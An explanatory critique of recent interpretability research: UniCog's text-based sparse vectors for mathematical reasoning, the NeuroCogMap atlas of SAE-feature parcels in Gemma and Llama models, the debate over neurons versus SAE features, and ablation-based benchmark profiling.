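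Liu and colleagues trained both networks on NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of about 860,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions, which they split into sentences. They then applied the posterior network to the six models' solutions to CogMath problems. They left out version 8, which has no standard answer, and treated each of the other eight versions as requiring a different ability.

The sparse step comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but UniCog's networks take in and reconstruct text instead of the studied model's activations.

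### What the versions have in common

For any two versions, between 82% and 97% of the active dimensions were the same. Two sets of 512 dimensions chosen at random would share 512 × 512 / 14,336, or about 18. Liu and colleagues also compared the CogMath solutions with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In sets of 512 dimensions, their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Comparison | Overlap | Shared | Not shared |
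| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two random sets | 3.57% | 18 | 494 |
| CogMath solutions and Wikipedia | 53.3% | 273 | 239 |
| The two least similar versions | 82% | 420 | 92 |
| The two most similar versions | 97% | 497 | 15 |

They call this pattern a Pareto principle, after the rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most of the effects. They interpret most dimensions as forming a "shared reasoning core" and the few others as specific to an ability.

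Random sets are a poor baseline for this claim. Mathematics and Wikipedia already share 15 times as many dimensions as chance predicts, so a large number must be active for almost any text. Different versions of a problem share another 147 to 224. These extra dimensions could reflect reasoning, mathematical vocabulary, or the story, since most versions are about Ali, Leila and the same sums of money. Comparing solutions to unrelated problems would show how much of the overlap comes from the shared story. Legal arguments would be a good test of the "reasoning core", because they contain reasoning but little mathematics.

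The chance figure also applies only to two sets of exactly 512 dimensions. Each version includes many sentences, and pooling their active dimensions would produce larger sets. If a pooled set contained a quarter of all dimensions, the overlap expected by chance would be 25%.

Liu and colleagues then used the dimensions that the versions do not share to classify solutions by ability, with a precision of 0.72, meaning that 72% of the solutions assigned to an ability belonged to it. Guessing among eight equally common abilities would give 12.5%, so these dimensions contain information about which version the model was answering.

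The text of a solution also carries information about which version of the problem was posed. A solution to the backward version solves for an unknown amount, and a good response to the third version states that something is missing. A classifier that only counts words might therefore reach 0.72 as well. A control task with random labels could expose memorisation, but only a text baseline like this would show whether Z adds anything.

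The researchers also measured distances between versions of a problem. They aligned the sequences of Z vectors from different solutions so that they could compare solutions of different lengths. The original problem was closest to the paraphrase and to the version with a redundant condition, while the missing-condition and backward versions were furthest apart. This ordering is sensible, but comparing the words of the solutions would probably give a similar one.

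### Whose states does Z describe?

The posterior network's only input is the text, so it would compute the same vector Z for a solution by GPT-4o and an identical one typed by a person. Z therefore cannot reveal a method that the text leaves out or misdescribes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 mentions carrying the 1, but this step did not appear in the trace of the model's features. Given that explanation, UniCog would still encode the carried 1.

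In Liu and colleagues' formal model, X stands for the studied model's activations, but they use the resulting sentences instead. They defend this substitution by arguing that the small network reproduces the larger models' sentences and token probabilities so accurately that its activations are a reliable proxy for theirs.

Part of their evidence is that the regenerated sentences overlap closely with the originals, and that the small network's average perplexity on each model's solutions was below 2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a value of 2 means the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of one half. But the network regenerates each sentence from a Z computed from that same sentence, so its success shows that Z stores the sentence well. It doesn't show that the network resembles the model that wrote the sentence,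 because a file-compression program can also restore a text perfectly without resembling its author's mind.

They regard the KL divergence between the small network and Qwen3-8B as more direct evidence. It was 1.61 on GSM8K and 1.57 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, which they call "quite low" for models that differ in size by a factor of 16. If they used natural logarithms and the usual direction, a divergence of 1.6 means that Qwen3-8B gives its own tokens, on geometric average, about five times (e^1.6) the probability that the small network does.

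*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares compression methods at KL values from 0.03 to 0.20. UniCog's KL value is eight times the top of that range. This is a demanding standard because a compressed model starts as a copy of the original, but a claim about another model's internal states requires one.

The KL value is also hard to reconcile with the perplexity. On text written by Qwen3-8B, the small network's average negative log probability equals the KL divergence plus Qwen's own uncertainty. A KL of 1.6 therefore implies a perplexity of at least about 5, but the reported perplexity is below 2. The researchers measured perplexity on CogMath problems, but CogMath draws partly on the same two collections, so the difference in data is unlikely to explain the gap. They may have calculated the KL in the opposite direction, or without giving the network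 Z. They report the KL only for Qwen3-8B, which comes from the same model family as the small network, so there is no such evidence for GPT-4o.

Even a tiny KL would not be enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that, like transformers, compare the final activation f(x) for a text x with a stored vector g(y) for each token y:

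p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and their vectors are varied enough, a linear transformation turns one model's final activations into the other's. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Their construction has three steps:

1. Give all the token vectors in the first model the same length, ρ.
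2. Build a second model in which the tokens have swapped vectors, and move the activations so that each one still points most closely towards the same token as before.
3. Increase ρ. Both models then give almost all the probability to the same token, and the KL approaches zero, but their activations remain arranged differently.

For example, the activation that leads to "Paris" might lie near the one for "Rome" in one model and near the one for "banana" in the other. The output would hardly show this difference, because both models would give the second most likely word almost no probability.

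The proof shows that such pairs of models can exist, not that they are common. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, some image classifiers with similar performance had very different activations, while wider networks trained on artificial data tended to be more alike. Researchers would therefore need to measure whether UniCog's small network resembles Qwen3-8B. Because Qwen3-8B is open-weight, they could record its activations during a solution and compare how well the activations and the text alone predict Z. UniCog includes no such comparison. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by building its map from the activations of the model it studies.

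Until someone makes that comparison, it is more accurate to treat UniCog as a behavioural test that uses a neural network to score the text.

### Do its dimensions correspond to abilities?

Even as a description of the text, Z supports claims about abilities only if each version of a problem represents a separate ability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a version may involve several abilities, but treat each as one for simplicity. This affects the main finding, because someone who solves the paraphrased problem about Ali does the same halving and addition as in the original. A 97% overlap between two versions may therefore mean that they require the same ability, rather than that two abilities share a core.

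The researchers name the lack of standard disentanglement metrics as a primary limitation. A representation is disentangled if its dimensions separate the factors behind the data, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes three common metrics, all of which require labels for the true factors:

- The mutual information gap (MIG) finds the two dimensions that carry most information about a factor and measures how far the best is ahead of the second.
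- Separated attribute predictability (SAP) makes a similar comparison, using the errors made when predicting the factor from each dimension.
- The disentanglement part of DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) measures whether each dimension is useful for predicting just one factor.

To apply them to UniCog, researchers would need to know which abilities each step of a solution requires, and Liu and colleagues say that no dataset of complex mathematical reasoning has such labels. Suppose these labels existed and half of all steps required arithmetic, so the arithmetic label had an entropy of 1 bit. If the best dimension carried 0.8 bits of information about that label and the second best carried 0.1, the MIG would be 0.7. If the best two dimensions each carried 0.8 bits, the MIG would be 0, even if neither carried any information about other abilities.

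UniCog describes an ability as a pattern across many dimensions, which would lower its MIG and SAP scores. DCI fits better, though all three measures have flaws. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives a small example with shapes and colours where a change that should raise all three scores lowers them, with SAP falling from 0.25 to 0.15. Good scores would therefore have strengthened the case without settling it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that MIG and DCI scores correlate strongly, so agreement between those two would add little.

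An intervention would test more directly what a dimension does. For example, researchers could raise the value of a supposed "backward reasoning" dimension and check whether the regenerated sentence starts to work backwards. UniCog reports no such interventions.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on UniCog, tried something similar with a closely related design in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*. Their design uses networks based on Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. Both the encoder and the decoder receive the earlier steps of the solution, so the sparse vector only has to store what is new in the current step.

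In one test, UniCog decoded the vector for a step in one problem in the context of another problem. Three language models rated how independent the result was of the first problem's background, with averages between 4.91 and 4.99 out of 5. In two case studies, changing dimensions shared by several steps altered the wording, while exchanging dimensions unique to a step altered the order of operations or the direction of the reasoning.

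These results show that the vector influences what the small decoder writes, but not that GPT-4o, or any other model that might have written the original step, contains a matching dimension. The encoder receives the finished step, so it is unsurprising that its features predict the step's length with an error of only about 2. The probes' accuracy in predicting correctness, 78.6% on GSM8K against 70.5% for always choosing the more common label, could also come from information in the finished step. That accuracy therefore does not establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models must partly know whether a step is correct while they are generating it.

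### Stronger vectors in wrong solutions

The average strength of Z was 1.1 to 2.0 times higher in wrong solutions than in right ones. It also varied between versions of a problem, with the largest increase over the original when a condition was missing. Liu and colleagues compare this to the extra mental effort people make when they lack information, and suggest that wrong reasoning brings in noise or redundant signals.

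Wrong solutions had stronger vectors than right ones even when the researchers compared solutions within the same 100-token range, so solution length does not explain the difference.

The training objective suggests a less psychological explanation. It penalizes large values, so the network should use them mainly for sentences that are hard to regenerate. The network was trained on worked solutions to solvable problems, so sentences from a confused solution, or from a response to an unsolvable problem, are probably unusual by comparison. The strength of Z may therefore measure how unusual a sentence is. To test this, researchers could train Qwen2.5-0.5B as an ordinary language model on the same solutions and see whether its perplexity separates right from wrong solutions equally well.

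Three dimensions were more than twice as strong in wrong solutions, although they were active 40% to 80% less often. They were among the most extreme of thousands of dimensions, so some of the effect could come from selecting them for that reason. Testing the same three dimensions on new problems would show how much.

Difficult problems could also produce both errors and unusual sentences. Liu and colleagues' last experiment avoids this confound by comparing several solutions to the same problem. They ranked the solutions by the average strength of their vectors and gave those with weaker vectors more weight in a vote on the final answer. With five solutions, the weights are 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, from the weakest vector to the strongest.

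Suppose two solutions to the problem about Ali give the correct answer, $71, and three give $121. If the two correct solutions have the weakest vectors, $71 wins by 5.5 votes to 4.5. This is the only one of the ten possible arrangements in which two solutions beat three, though one other gives a tie. Four matching solutions always outvote the fifth. The method is therefore mostly majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, with an adjustment for close votes.

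The fair comparison is with self-consistency, because both methods use several solutions. The table shows average accuracy in percent over GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions:

| Model | One solution | Self-consistency | More weight for longer solutions | UniCog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.9 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
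| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.9 | 59.3 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 41.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.5 points is UniCog's improvement over a single GPT-4o solution. Its gain over self-consistency is 4.3 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 to 1.6 points for the other models.

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Almost nine tenths of GPT-4o's gain over self-consistency comes from fewer than five additional AIME problems. For DeepSeek-V3.2, most of the gain comes from one additional problem. Qwen3-8B gained only on GSM8K, where its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 96.2%, but giving more weight to longer solutions was enough to reach 95.8%.

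Still, across the four models and four sets of problems, UniCog beat self-consistency ten times, tied four times and lost twice, by 0.2 points each time. This suggests that the strength of Z contains some information about whether a solution is right, beyond its length and the number of other solutions that agree with it. Yang and colleagues' weighted vote had a similarly small effect on larger models. With a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, it solved one more problem than self-consistency on AIME 2024 and the same number on AIME 2025 and MATH-500.

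### What a surrogate can predict

A model can help predict another model's errors even though the two have different internal states. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, paired GPT-4's answers with confidence scores from Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that answered the same questions. They discarded more and more of the least confident answers and averaged the accuracy of those that remained at each step. This average was 80.5% with GPT-4's own stated confidence and 82.1% with Llama 2's probabilities. Random scores would have given 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy.

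Shrivastava and colleagues explain that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. GPT-4 also stated the same confidence, 0.9, for half of its answers, so those answers could not be ranked by stated confidence. Combining the two scores gave 83.4%, so each contained information that the other lacked. These findings do not require Llama 2's activations to resemble GPT-4's.

Surrogates can also detect errors in another model's text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four "observer" models as they processed responses from other models. The probes separated responses with unsupported claims from those without at an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same observers whether the response was supported gave only 0.418 to 0.728. Here the observers' activations added information beyond their own verdicts, but that information was about the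 text and doesn't reveal the state of the model that wrote it.

A separate model reading a text can sometimes detect invented content as well as a probe on the model that wrote it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find where invented content begins in text by Mistral-7B. With one family of detectors, using Qwen worked as well as or better than using Mistral's own activations, but with two simpler detectors it worked slightly worse. One model can therefore help catch errors in another's text, but its success is weak evidence about the other model's internal computations.

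To show that a model's activations contain more information than its text, researchers have to compare the two directly. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that repeats its internal processing. It took responses that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens and predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But a fine-tuned language model given the same text was a stronger baseline, and across questions the activations did not beat every text-based method. Some extra signal from the activations did remain in comparisons between two answers to the same question. Researchers could run the same test for UniCog with Qwen3-8B by training one version of the posterior network on the model's text and another on its activations,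 then testing both on right and wrong solutions to the same problems.

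## NeuroCogMap: grouping internal features into functions

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, by Sun, Lu and colleagues, maps a model's abilities from its activations, whereas UniCog works from the text of a solution. The idea comes from brain atlases, which divide the cortex into areas called parcels that have different functions. In NeuroCogMap, a parcel is a group of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to similar texts. Its features can come from several layers, and it has no location in the model.

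The main map describes Gemma2-2B, a base model with 2 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues also mapped Llama-3.1-8B, another base model, and Gemma2-9B-IT, which had further training to follow instructions.

### From test questions to a map

The researchers built the map in six steps:

1. They searched 5,683 conference papers about language models for the abilities that the papers test. After merging overlapping terms they had 45 capabilities, each with the datasets used to test it.
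2. They ran questions and answers from these datasets through the model and recorded how active each SAE feature was in each sentence of the answer. For Gemma2-2B this covered 26 layers with 16,384 features each, or about 426,000 features.
3. They discarded features that were active in 3% of sentences or fewer, or that responded too broadly, and grouped the rest into 270 parcels.
4. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, received keywords and up to 50 of the texts on which each parcel was most active. It wrote a name and a description.
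5. They linked parcels to capabilities.
6. They sorted the capabilities into four layers, called perception, representation, abstraction and application. The order draws on Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals by complexity.

In the third step, "too broadly" has an exact meaning. If x is a feature's activation in each sentence, its selectivity is

G = 1 − mean(|x|)² / mean(x²)

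A feature that is equally active in every sentence has a G of 0. One that is equally active in 5% of sentences and silent in the rest has a G of 0.95. For Gemma2-2B, the researchers kept the more selective half, then assigned each feature to the parcel with the lowest cost:

cost = 1 − cosine similarity to the parcel's average + 0.01 × average distance in layers

Features that are active in the same sentences are therefore grouped together, with a slight preference for features in neighbouring layers. Dividing the features into 270 parcels gave the best combined score among the numbers tried, from 10 to 300. A statistical measure of the parcels made up 40% of that score, and the quality and distinctness of their descriptions, judged largely by a language model, made up 60%. Repeating the procedure with 16 combinations of settings gave fairly similar parcels, with an average overlap of 0.79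 on a scale where 1 means identical.

The link between a capability and a parcel also combines different kinds of evidence:

link = ½ z(measured score) + ½ z(text similarity)

Here z expresses each score in standard deviations from the average. Half of the measured score is how active the parcel is on the capability's datasets, and half is how much steering with the parcel changes the probability of the right answers. Text similarity compares the parcel's description with the capability's definition. So only about a quarter of a link's score comes from the parcel's effect on the model's output, while half comes from text similarity.

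### One parcel and its label

Parcel 14 in the atlas is named "Contradiction Analysis". Its features come from layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. According to its description, it detects when one statement refutes another and responds to words such as "not" and "never". The atlas links it to language understanding. The paper's overview also shows it with robustness, an application-layer ability to stay reliable under attack or in changed conditions.

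The mention of "not" and "never" calls for caution. Datasets of contradictory sentences contain many negations, so a group of features that only detects negation would be most active on much the same texts, and GPT-OSS-20B might well describe it the same way. To tell whether a group detects contradiction or only negation, one could test it on contradictions without negation ("The shop was full at noon" and "The shop was empty at noon") and on negations without contradiction.

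To build the map, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma2-2B each question together with its correct answer and recorded activations while the model processed that answer. The model did not have to solve anything, so the map would include parcels for causal reasoning even if the model failed every causal question. A link between a parcel and an ability therefore shows which features respond to material used for testing that ability. We still need a behavioural test to learn whether the model has the ability.

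### How well the descriptions predict activation

The researchers first checked whether the texts that activate a parcel resemble one another. They took the ten most activating texts for each parcel and compared them using a text-embedding model:

| | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers with SAE features | 26 | 3 | 32 |
| Parcels | 270 | 270 | 240 |
| Similarity within a parcel | 0.638 | 0.551 | 0.628 |
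| Similarity between parcels | 0.433 | 0.421 | 0.434 |

For Gemma2-2B, the test statistic has the highest value possible with 270 parcels, so every parcel passed. But the test is easy to pass, because the clustering groups features that respond to the same sentences. A parcel that is active mainly on one chemistry exam would pass whether it responds to the chemistry or to the format of the questions.

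A better test is whether a description predicts activation on new texts. GPT-OSS-20B estimated how active each parcel would be, given a text and the ten parcel descriptions closest to it. The texts came from 40 datasets not used to build the map. In Gemma2-2B, the estimates matched the real activations better than those based on random clusters, neurons or keywords alone. In the larger models, the correlation between estimated and real activations was 0.210 for Gemma2-9B-IT and 0.270 for Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.150 and 0.170 for the best alternative. The descriptions contain some information about the parcels, but correlations of 0.210 and 0.270 correspond to only about 4% and 7% of the variation in activation.

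This result matters more than the others because the measured activations can show that the language model is wrong. Elsewhere, the same two models both make the claims and check them. GPT-OSS-20B helps to match parcels between Gemma and Llama by their descriptions, then judges whether the matched parcels have similar functions, so it is unsurprising that they do better than random pairs. Sun and colleagues also tested whether the activation of one parcel predicts that of its partner on held-out sentences. Matched parcels again did better than random pairs, which is real evidence that they have something in common.

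The four layers have the same weakness. Parcels in the first three layers resembled the description of their own layer more than the descriptions of the other layers, with similarities of 0.541, 0.503 and 0.452. But the researchers had sorted capabilities into layers partly by their definitions, and had linked parcels to capabilities partly by wording, so some resemblance was inevitable. In a separate experiment with small models trained from scratch on facts about invented people, practice at retrieving single facts helped the models combine two facts. This supports the idea that some skills build on others, but the experiment did not involve parcels.

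Three people with undergraduate training in computer science reviewed a sample of 60 descriptions. By majority vote, 52 passed and another four passed in part. The reviewers rated the descriptions 4.46 out of 5 for faithfulness to the most activating texts. But they saw each description next to those texts, so they judged whether it was plausible, and a plausible label like "Contradiction Analysis" can still be wrong about texts with intermediate activation.

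### What suppressing a parcel proves

If a parcel contributes to a capability, suppressing it should make the right answers on that capability's datasets less probable. This happened in all three models, and more so for linked parcels than for unrelated ones. The paper gives figures for the two larger models, which I have converted here into approximate drops in the probability of each answer token:

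| Suppressed unit | Linked | Unrelated | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top parcel, Gemma2-9B-IT | 10% | 3% | ≤ 0.01 |
| Top parcel, Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 16% | ≤ 0.01 |
| Top capability, Gemma2-9B-IT | 14% | 8% | 0.14 |
| Top capability, Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 14% | ≤ 0.05 |

Suppressing capabilities gave the weaker results. The difference for the second-ranked capability was not significant in either model (p = 0.07 and 0.29).

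Selection probably inflates the figures for parcels. Sun and colleagues ranked parcels partly by how much steering changed the answers, then tested the highest-ranked ones by steering again. Some parcels rank highly by luck, and the same luck also raises their scores in the second test unless it uses new examples. They mention held-out examples for their comparison of activations but not for suppression. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in Llama.

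The strength of the intervention is a more serious problem. To suppress a parcel, the researchers changed the residual stream h at every token:

h′ = h − Σ mᵢwᵢ

The sum covers all features in the parcel, where wᵢ is a feature's direction and mᵢ is its highest activation anywhere in the test texts. Suppose a feature's maximum is 20 and its current activation is 3. Removing it would mean subtracting 3, but this procedure subtracts 20, even where the feature is inactive. That pushes the model well outside its normal range. The push is also bigger for parcels with many features or high maximum activations, and the researchers had favoured highly active parcels when they chose the links. They drew the unrelated parcels at random, without matching the size of the push. A fair control would use random directions of equal length, as in other steering experiments.

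In another test, the researchers strengthened one parcel at a time and checked whether the model's text moved closer to the parcel's description. When they tried several strengths, they counted the best result and left out examples where the text did not change. If the text changed at random, and each of four strengths had an independent 50% chance of moving it closer, at least one would do so about 94% of the time.

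### Two patterns behind false answers

Hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model, allow a comparison with behavioural tests. Sun and colleagues summarise each finished answer in 12 numbers, such as the total activation of parcels that are usually stronger in true answers. A simple classifier then estimates whether the answer is a hallucination. Its average AUROC over six datasets was 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT, higher than for any of the alternatives they tried. For Llama-3.1-8B, they give the full comparison on two datasets:

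| Method | Evidence | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroCogMap | Activations | 0.691 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary probe | Activations | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Agreement between sampled answers | 0.673 | 0.496 |
| Perplexity | Output probabilities | 0.638 | 0.624 |
| Entropy | Output probabilities | 0.625 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Output probabilities | 0.586 | 0.548 |
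| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings in sampled answers | 0.580 | 0.549 |

The best behavioural score trails NeuroCogMap's classifier by 0.018 on NQ-Open and 0.039 on TruthfulQA. The classifier was trained on labelled answers, while each behavioural method gave a single untrained score. A classifier that combined all five behavioural scores might close gaps of this size.

The lead over the ordinary probe doesn't show that parcels are the right units either. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so with a fifth of them held out, the ordinary probe had to fit weights for thousands of dimensions from about 650 examples. Fitting weights for twelve numbers is much easier. The natural comparison would be with twelve numbers computed from random groups of features, but the paper doesn't include it.

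The classifier works on finished answers, so it can also detect differences that a reader would see in the text. It recognised failures to refuse harmful requests with an average AUROC of 0.99 in both Gemma models, but a refusal usually differs from a set of instructions in its first few words. On a test of social bias in Gemma2-2B, NeuroCogMap scored 1.000 and the ordinary probe scored 0.999.

Sun and colleagues also claim that the same visible error has different internal causes. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, while NQ-Open asks plain factual questions. In Gemma2-2B, parcels such as "Binary Fact-Check" were more active in true answers on TruthfulQA, while "Country Identification" and "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval" were more active in false ones. On NQ-Open, "Country Identification" was instead more active in true answers, by almost the same amount (39.7,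 against 39.3 for false answers on TruthfulQA). Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's errors come from failing to check a tempting association on TruthfulQA, and from failing to coordinate its retrieval of facts on NQ-Open.

No behavioural score in the table could show that distinction. But the researchers measured the parcels on the words of the answer, and an answer that names a country will activate features for countries. True answers may name countries more often than false ones do on NQ-Open, and less often on TruthfulQA. Comparing true and false answers to the same question, matched for the kind of thing they name, would remove this explanation.

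The evidence for a failure to check is also uneven. "Binary Fact-Check" has a p-value of 0.0068, but if that value is not corrected for the number of tests, about two of the 270 parcels would reach it by chance. The link between "Veracity-Check Module" and "Affirmation Detector", which the researchers cite as a monitoring circuit, has a p-value of 0.0087 among some 36,000 possible pairs. The evidence is stronger for the capabilities called verification and judgment, which have p-values below 0.001 among 45 capabilities, though their names depend on the text-based links.

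Steering provides some support. Strengthening parcels associated with true answers and weakening those associated with false ones raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on NQ-Open, to 46.1%, and by 3.0 points on TruthfulQA, to 29.9%. These gains are relative to the unsteered model, so it is unclear how much they depend on the choice of parcels.

### Tests borrowed from neuroscience

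Sun and colleagues also compared the map with human brain activity. Eight people had listened to stories in an MRI scanner, and the researchers used Gemma2-2B's activations for the same stories to predict activity in ten language-related areas of the cortex. Predictions from the 270 parcels had a correlation of 0.407 with the recordings, compared with 0.367 for predictions from the model's ordinary activations. Using 270 parcel values instead of 2,304 ordinary activations may itself reduce overfitting, so the difference is only modest evidence that the parcels resemble anything in the brain.

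Neuroscience also offers a more direct way to find the parts of a system that serve a function. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) explains that a localiser compares a task that requires the function with a closely matched task that doesn't. For the human language network, the localiser usually compares sentences with strings of nonwords. According to *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025), this isolates responses to language from activity related to arithmetic or working memory.

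AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the idea to language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) adopts their procedure, with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the two conditions. It records the activation of every unit at the last token, ignores the sign, and calculates how clearly the two conditions differ:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

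Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of sentences in each condition. If a unit averages 2.0 in one condition and 1.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 sentences in each, t is about 5.7. The 1% of units with the highest t count as the network. In a model with the dimensions of Gemma2-2B, that would be 599 of the 59,904 numbers in the residual stream across all layers.

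AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating the units selected by a language localiser substantially impaired performance on language tasks, according to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the method may have selected units with unusually large activations. Setting such units to zero could impair performance for reasons unrelated to language. Random units are a weak control because few of them will have such large activations. A better control would be units that are just as active but show no preference for sentences. NeuroCogMap's suppressed parcels present the same problem, since the size of the disturbance differs between the groups.

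Localisers have a clear advantage in labelling because the researcher decides in advance what the two conditions share and how they differ, so no language model has to guess the function from examples. A localiser for "Contradiction Analysis", for example, could compare contradictory and compatible sentence pairs with equal numbers of negations. But localisers find only functions that someone thought to look for, and a poorly matched control can lead researchers to give the wrong units a convincing name. NeuroCogMap seems more useful for suggesting functions, and localisers for checking them.

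### SAE features or single neurons

Sun and colleagues grouped SAE features rather than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP that adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to interpret than this suggests, which would make a separately trained SAE less necessary.

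In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, meaning that similarly few of them are needed to explain an output. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

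Much of the disagreement is about whether to look at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

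Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote the descriptions after experimenting on each neuron. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles what the neuron responds to. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's activations from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating it.

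In NeuroCogMap's prediction test, neurons did worse than SAE features. The test used Gemma2-2B and descriptions based on lists of examples, so it doesn't show how neurons in a larger model would do with descriptions based on experiments. Using neurons would at least avoid one known problem with SAEs, which can produce features with good descriptions even in untrained networks.

Not everyone accepts the case for neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search,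 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if most neurons can be interpreted individually, models use a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Describing an ability in such a model still requires grouping its components, and the problems with NeuroCogMap's labels, links and controls would arise for groups of neurons too.

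## Which abilities a benchmark draws on: ablation compared with score patterns

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, and its name usually suggests what it measures, such as logic for LogiQA or common sense for CommonsenseQA. Sun and colleagues relied on such labels when they linked NeuroCogMap's parcels to capabilities. Researchers can check a label by damaging the parts of a model that serve one ability and seeing which scores fall. They can also use behaviour alone, comparing many models to see which scores rise and fall together.

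### Damaging one ability at a time

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ten different ways, one for each of these abilities:

- analogical reasoning
- commonsense and causal reasoning
- contextual recall (finding details in a given passage)
- deductive reasoning
- inductive reasoning
- long-term knowledge recall
- quantitative reasoning
- understanding semantic relationships, such as who is whose grandmother
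- spatial and geometrical reasoning
- temporal reasoning

For each ability, they went through four steps:

1. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require the ability. Ten postgraduates and early-career researchers later reviewed a sample and picked the intended ability for 92.2% of the questions.
2. They trained a copy of Llama on these questions to find out which parameters matter for them. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training and then uses for every text.
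3. In the original model, they set the most important 1.024% of the MLP parameters to zero.
4. They ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks.

The importance of a parameter θ in the second step is

I(θ) = |∂L/∂θ · θ|

where L is the model's error on the questions. This estimates how much the error would change if θ were zero. The result of the fourth step is the Ability Impact Score (AIS):

AIS = (original accuracy − accuracy after ablation) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

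Suppose a model scores 75% on a four-option test and 65% after ablation. Chance is 25%, so the AIS is the 10-point drop divided by the model's original 50-point margin over chance, or 0.2. A negative AIS means the model scored higher after ablation.

Unlike the internal methods described so far, this one works on parameters and does not use activations. It is still a form of ablation, because zeroing a parameter changes the activations the model computes on every text.

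### Profiles that do not match the names

In Llama, several benchmarks depended most on an ability other than the one they are known for:

| Benchmark | Expected ability | Its AIS | Highest AIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school-level word problems) | Quantitative | 0.060 | Knowledge recall, 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive | 0.019 | Temporal and commonsense, both 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 0.026 | Inductive, 0.064 |
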